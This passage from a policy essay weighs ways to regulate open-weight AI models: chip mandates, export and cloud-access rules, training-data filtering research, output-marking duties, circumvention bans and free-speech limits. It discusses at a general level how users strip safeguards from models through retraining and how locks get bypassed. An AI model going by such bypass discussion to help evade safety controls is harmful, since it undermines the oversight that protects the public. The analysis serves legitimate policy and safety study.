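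Washington's bill suggested that printers could accept jobs only from approved slicers and require a digital watermark or similar authentication to show each job's source. The control would again depend on a secret, because an altered slicer would fail unless it could produce the authentication. This resembles a chip that runs only approved models, and it has the same drawback, because anyone who wrote a new slicer would need permission to use it.

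Even if new printers were well locked, people could still use unlocked ones. EFF points out that a determined person could build a printer from common components. The sales bans also let owners keep the printers they already have, and Lieb cites an industry estimate of more than three million worldwide. Blocking may also stop lawful print jobs, since a harmless bracket or a film prop can resemble part of a gun. California exempts printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, but EFF objects that this leaves out amateurs who make costumes.

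Supporters are more concerned with people who would not build their own printer. Everytown, a gun-control group that supported the California bill, cites the case of an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom held two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. The state's police chiefs and medical association also backed the bill. If many people who print guns are teenagers with shop-bought machines, a modest obstacle could prevent some shootings even though an expert could get past it. Because gun violence is a widespread harm, even a partial reduction is valuable.

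The size of that benefit is hard to estimate. According to Lieb, US authorities received nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. These figures do not separate printed guns from those made with kits or other tools, and some of the increase might come from police reporting more of the guns they find.

The courts may rule before anyone can measure the effect. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Newsom signs new gun control laws*, expects challenges under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, to some of the ten gun laws that California's governor signed that month. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* argues that New York's law has a firmer legal basis than an agency rule would, because the legislature passed it. The law therefore avoids the lack of agency authority that ended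 the broadcast flag rule, but that doesn't settle whether a digital gun design is protected speech.

### How much four cases can prove

Encrypted television fits the missing-secret argument well, since a maker without a key cannot offer the encrypted channels. NVIDIA's limit fits it too, because miners could replace the restricted program with another that did the same work. But only one case has both a secret and a known outcome, and other differences could explain that outcome. Television manufacturers are large companies that need good relations with broadcasters, whereas the miners were thousands of strangers with money to gain.

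The router rules also show that open software does not always defeat a mandate. They suggest that a narrow lock can work without closing the whole machine, although manufacturers may close it anyway if that is cheaper. This makes a locked location check on AI chips more plausible than a locked list of models. Regulators also have a reason to specify what manufacturers must leave open, because TP-Link first responded to a rule about radios by locking everything.

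Four cases are too few to give a success rate, especially when people remember them for the arguments they caused and more easily overlook quiet successes. Colour photocopiers, for example, have blocked copies of many banknotes for years, and few people complain. This example favours mandates more than NVIDIA's does, but central banks can print a recognisable pattern on their notes, whereas nobody can make the owner of an altered model keep a pattern in its weights.

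The 3D-printer laws could provide better evidence because governments will have to define a standard for machines that people can reprogram. New York's working group, due to report in 2027, will have to decide whether blocking is feasible on a printer whose owner can replace the firmware. A detailed answer would be more useful to chip regulators than the comparison with television.

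## Could the law bind developers, hosts and cloud firms instead?

Laws already bind some of the companies that build open-weight models, distribute them or rent out the computers that run them. Since November 2026 the US has restricted foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and California and the European Union require some developers to mark AI-generated content. But these laws have little effect on someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer in the United States. A chip mandate might affect that person, but no US agency has clear authority to impose one on chips sold there.

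### What authority would a chip mandate need?

The broadcast flag rule failed because Judge Edwards held that the FCC had authority over televisions only while they were receiving a signal. A rule for AI chips would likewise need a law giving an agency power over the chip when it blocks a computation, which might be years after its sale.

The FCC has express power to limit radio interference from electronic devices, which supported its rules on Wi-Fi routers. That power would not help here, because a GPU causes no more interference when it runs a dangerous model than when it runs a harmless one.

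Export-control law is a better candidate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch regulate exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers" of sensitive items, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. The Commerce Department can therefore regulate a chip in Malaysia long after it arrived, a kind of continuing authority the FCC lacked. Cremean (2026) writes in a law journal that the act also covers some goods made abroad with US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of NVIDIA's advanced chips.

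But when a company in Texas buys a chip and keeps it there, nobody exports it, and changing how the chip is used is not an in-country transfer. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the US can count as an export, but that rule covers the release of technical knowledge and does not give Commerce general control over what an American does with a chip.

Export rules might still bring security features to chips sold in the United States. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that Commerce can already make such features a condition of export licences. Manufacturers might then build them into every chip to avoid producing two designs. But Commerce would need another law to make American owners keep them switched on.

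An export rule would be harder to challenge in court than the broadcast flag was for the libraries. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers are mostly limited to claiming that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. A domestic rule under another statute would usually lack this protection. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

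*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a memo published by the Institute for Law & AI, reviews other laws that might be used to oversee these models. The most promising include the Defense Production Act, which concerns industrial supplies for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the memo concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models and critical hardware "would almost certainly require new legislation". The emergency law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it looks even less promising since the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

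Even the government's export powers have disputed limits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) examined whether existing law allowed the administration to combine a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips with a security review in the US before the chips were exported.

Congress could settle the matter with a law, as the Chip Security Act would do for location checks on exported chips. Shut-off controls are more contentious. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that a bill requiring kill switches for AI agents would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip that let the government obtain its users' keys, and it failed after a researcher found a flaw and hardly anyone bought it. The comparison is more useful as a warning about security than about legal authority, because Congress can authorize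 an agency to require a bad design.

### Developers before release

If a developer can keep a dangerous ability out of the weights before publishing them, every copy has that protection, including copies on laptops, which a rule for data-centre chips would not cover.

The tenfold gain in resistance that the *Singapore Consensus* cites comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, with no noticeable loss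 of general ability.

The researchers then retrained the models on biological-threat text to test how well the protection lasted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. The test was demanding by the standards of the field, but 300 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of the original training text, so the result does not show what a well-funded laboratory could do. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

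Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data, which let them keep the useful parts of a document. Their largest filtered model was about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because governments are worried about models far larger than those tested.

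Filtering depends on correctly labelling a huge amount of text, and any filter will miss some. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates more labelling mistakes. During training, it steers what the model learns from labelled text into a reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero before release. The researchers tested it by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a very small model, with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The method did well in this test. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that made the model forget after training.

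All three experiments removed a body of knowledge that a model can do without. Hacking knowledge is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming, and a developer who took out everything useful to an attacker would also make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is uncertain how much this reduces the risk. Filtering therefore looks most useful against biological weapons, where even one attack could be unacceptable and a chip mandate that some people evade is weakest.

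A developer can also test how dangerous its model might become if others modify it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The resulting model was weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release. A law could require the same test, though comparing each new model with existing ones allows the accepted risk to rise a little with every release.

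Few laws require any of these precautions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of that threshold.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks even if the weights are open. Below the threshold, developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

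Somebody who alters an open model can become its legal provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Meta used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on a million tokens takes about one five-millionth of that. So the Commission's test would cover another AI company that largely retrained a model, but not a person who removed its safeguards at home.

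### Hosting sites and marking duties

Hosting sites are an attractive target for regulators because there are few large ones and most people download model weights from them. California has given these sites a duty that resembles the broadcast flag rule. The original AI Transparency Act of 2024 covered companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden marker, or "latent disclosure", in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The marker identifies the company, the system and the time of creation.

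AB 853 amended the act in October 2025 to cover websites and apps that offer Californians the weights or source code of generative AI systems. From January 2027, these sites and apps may not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required disclosures. Large social media, messaging and search platforms will have to detect provenance data and show it to users.

Under the act's own robustness requirement, the marker must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. This standard is much higher than the FCC's ordinary-user test, but it protects the marker in a finished picture, not the part of the program that adds it. If a developer's program adds the marker after the model makes a picture, anyone who can edit the program can remove that step, just as GNU Radio's users could have deleted a flag check. A developer can build the marking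 into the weights instead, but users can retrain the weights.

California uses licence contracts to deal with altered systems. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. This could work well when the licensee is another business, but it fits poorly with a public download, because the developer doesn't know who has the file, and popular open source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 contain no such condition. Revoking a licence also wouldn't delete the user's copy.

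The EU's marking duty is broader in that it includes text. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-detectable form, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from this one. However, the duty falls on the provider of a *system*, and the act treats weights without a user interface or similar parts as a *model*. A developer who publishes only weights could therefore argue that the duty falls on whoever builds an application around them. EFF made a similar argument for GNU Radio when it said a program was not a "component".

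| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | If a user alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: mark AI images, video and audio | Providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Provider must revoke the licence if it finds out |
| California: do not knowingly offer systems that omit the marker | Sites that host weights or code | 1 January 2027 | Site must stop offering the altered version if it knows |
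| EU: mark AI output, including text | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026; EU negotiators agreed to give existing systems until 2 December | Depends on whether the user becomes a provider |
| EU: assess and reduce systemic risk | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A small alteration does not make the user a provider |

California's hosting duty could make unmarked image generators harder to find. The word "knowingly" spares hosts from testing every upload, which would be impractical for a site with millions of models, but it would also leave many altered versions up until somebody complained. The EU's act places no such duty on hosts. Neither marking law is meant to stop models from giving dangerous answers, so even full compliance would not protect against biological weapons or hacking.

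### Why cloud firms are easier to supervise

A cloud firm knows who pays, how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. It also controls the machines, so a customer usually can't falsify the readings that workload classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's depend on.

For years US export rules made little use of this advantage. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in a country even if shipping the same chips there required a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access the "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

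The Commerce Department narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, when an interim rule from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

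The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving such a customer after buying the chips, the change of use requires a licence. Data centres that already had these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says Commerce made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, which may lead to disputes.

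"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. For a chip, this measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so:

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

That is a small cluster for a leading AI company, but plenty for inference. H200 chips have the same processing speed and more memory, and ten of them can hold the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so 758 could run about 75 copies. They could also train a model using as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would take about three months at full speed, or seven at a more realistic 40%. The threshold would slow Chinese developers who want to train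 the largest models, but it would not stop them from running existing ones.

The rule is not designed to find criminals either. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, and a customer spending that much would use a tiny fraction of 758 chips. To detect such an attack, a cloud firm would have to look at what the customer was doing, which could conflict with the confidential computing that cloud firms sell.

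The licence duty depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, even though parts of the rule refer to data centres "wherever located". Chips that an American cloud firm buys and keeps in the US do not fit easily into any of these categories. A broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Latham & Watkins says it would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items inside the US.

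The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "by a foreign person" through a network. The Senate version is narrower and would cover only foreign persons "of concern" who use cloud infrastructure, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Neither version would apply to an American customer of an American cloud firm, let alone to an American who owns the chip.

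Commerce proposed a more general identity check in January 2024. US cloud firms would have had to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. It too covered only foreign customers, so a duty to check domestic ones would need a new law.

The November rule also removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the control, but Commerce never enforced it. It applied to "certain advanced closed-weight" models, so it would not have restricted open weights.

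### Bans on circumvention

A government can punish people who break a protection instead of making the protection stronger. The usual model is section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids making or supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. A first offence committed deliberately and for profit carries up to five years in prison.

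Section 1201 did not help the studios with the broadcast flag. A receiver could ignore the flag without breaking any encryption, and under one clause of the section, electronics makers need not design their products to respond to any particular protection. The studios needed the FCC's rule because copyright law allowed manufacturers to ignore the flag.

Published weights have no access control either. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati considered a similar problem in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers ran an authentication check to block rival cartridges, and Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the printers' software. The court disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. A chip that refused to run a model would be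 in much the same position if its owner could read the weights and use them on another machine.

A chip's usage limit would be difficult to protect under section 1201, even if it had a strong lock, because the section protects copyrighted works on behalf of their owners. A limit on total computation is meant to protect the public, not a copyrighted work. Whether model weights qualify for copyright is also unsettled, since an automatic process produces them. Congress would probably have to make it an offence to disable a required chip function or sell tools for doing so.

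A ban on bypass tools would cover suppliers of purpose-built bypasses, whom the FCC's robustness requirement did not reach. It would deter repair shops, cloud firms and other businesses with assets to lose. If removing a chip limit took specialist work on each machine, the limit would also be easier to defend, because nobody could openly sell that service.

Such a law would work less well against software that people give away. In 2000 film studios won a court order against a magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, but such software was still freely available online in 2003.

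A ban could also discourage people from testing the chips. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's security system hard to inspect even without a law against doing so. Copyright law exempts some security research, and the Librarian of Congress grants further exemptions every three years, but researchers have long complained that these leave them unsure what is legal. A government that relied on a chip for public safety would want outsiders to look for flaws in it, so any new offence would need a clear exception for security research.

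### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

The US First Amendment limits any law that would stop Americans from publishing code, and it might also limit laws against publishing model weights. Most of the argument comes from three cases.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a government licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled in his favour. It held that the source code was expression and that the licence system was a prior restraint, a rule that lets the government stop speech before it happens. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it again. The appeals opinion is therefore not binding, though people often cite *Bernstein* as settled law.

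Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website and challenged the export rules that restricted this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

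The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned the magazine that had posted DeCSS. The appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech but upheld the order against the magazine. It reasoned that DeCSS also unlocked DVDs, and that the government could regulate this function if the harm was serious enough and the rule did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

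In the dispute over GNU Radio, the MPAA cited *Corley* in support of the broadcast flag rule. EFF (2004) replied that *Corley* required courts to examine such rules closely, and that a rule that made it unlawful for GNU Radio to publish its full source code would be unconstitutional. EFF was right that the decision required close examination, but the publisher in *Corley* lost under that standard.

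EFF's better argument was that the rule lacked supporting evidence. Under a Supreme Court case on cable television, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it. EFF said that the flag's supporters had not documented a single digital broadcast being shared over the internet, and that the rule's other gaps would defeat its purpose anyway. It also said that the FCC had not looked for less restrictive alternatives.

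The protection for source code extends only partly to weights. The court in *Junger* relied on programmers' ability to read source code, whereas nobody can read billions of weights and understand what they express. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and the court in *Corley* protected code even though it was functional. A court might well accept that publishing weights is sometimes speech but still allow the government to regulate what the model can do.

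The government would have better evidence of harm than the FCC had. Epoch AI's tests with GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox, while the broadcast flag's supporters were mostly predicting future copying. The government would have more trouble showing that a ban would reduce the harm, because Americans could still download comparable weights published in China. A ban would also cover far more lawful activity than the order against DeCSS did, because DeCSS mainly unlocked DVDs, while people use the same open-weight model to write software, translate letters and summarise contracts.

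The law's form would also affect how well it held up in court. Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing would raise the objection in *Bernstein* most directly, especially if officials could refuse it without clear standards or a deadline. A duty to test a model and report the results would be easier to defend. Under a duty to filter training data, the government would be telling a publisher which subjects to leave out, and courts are usually most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content.

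A chip mandate largely avoids this problem because it regulates a machine and leaves everyone free to publish weights. The legal difficulty is whether regulators have authority to impose it. Congress can grant that authority with an ordinary statute, but it cannot override the First Amendment that way.
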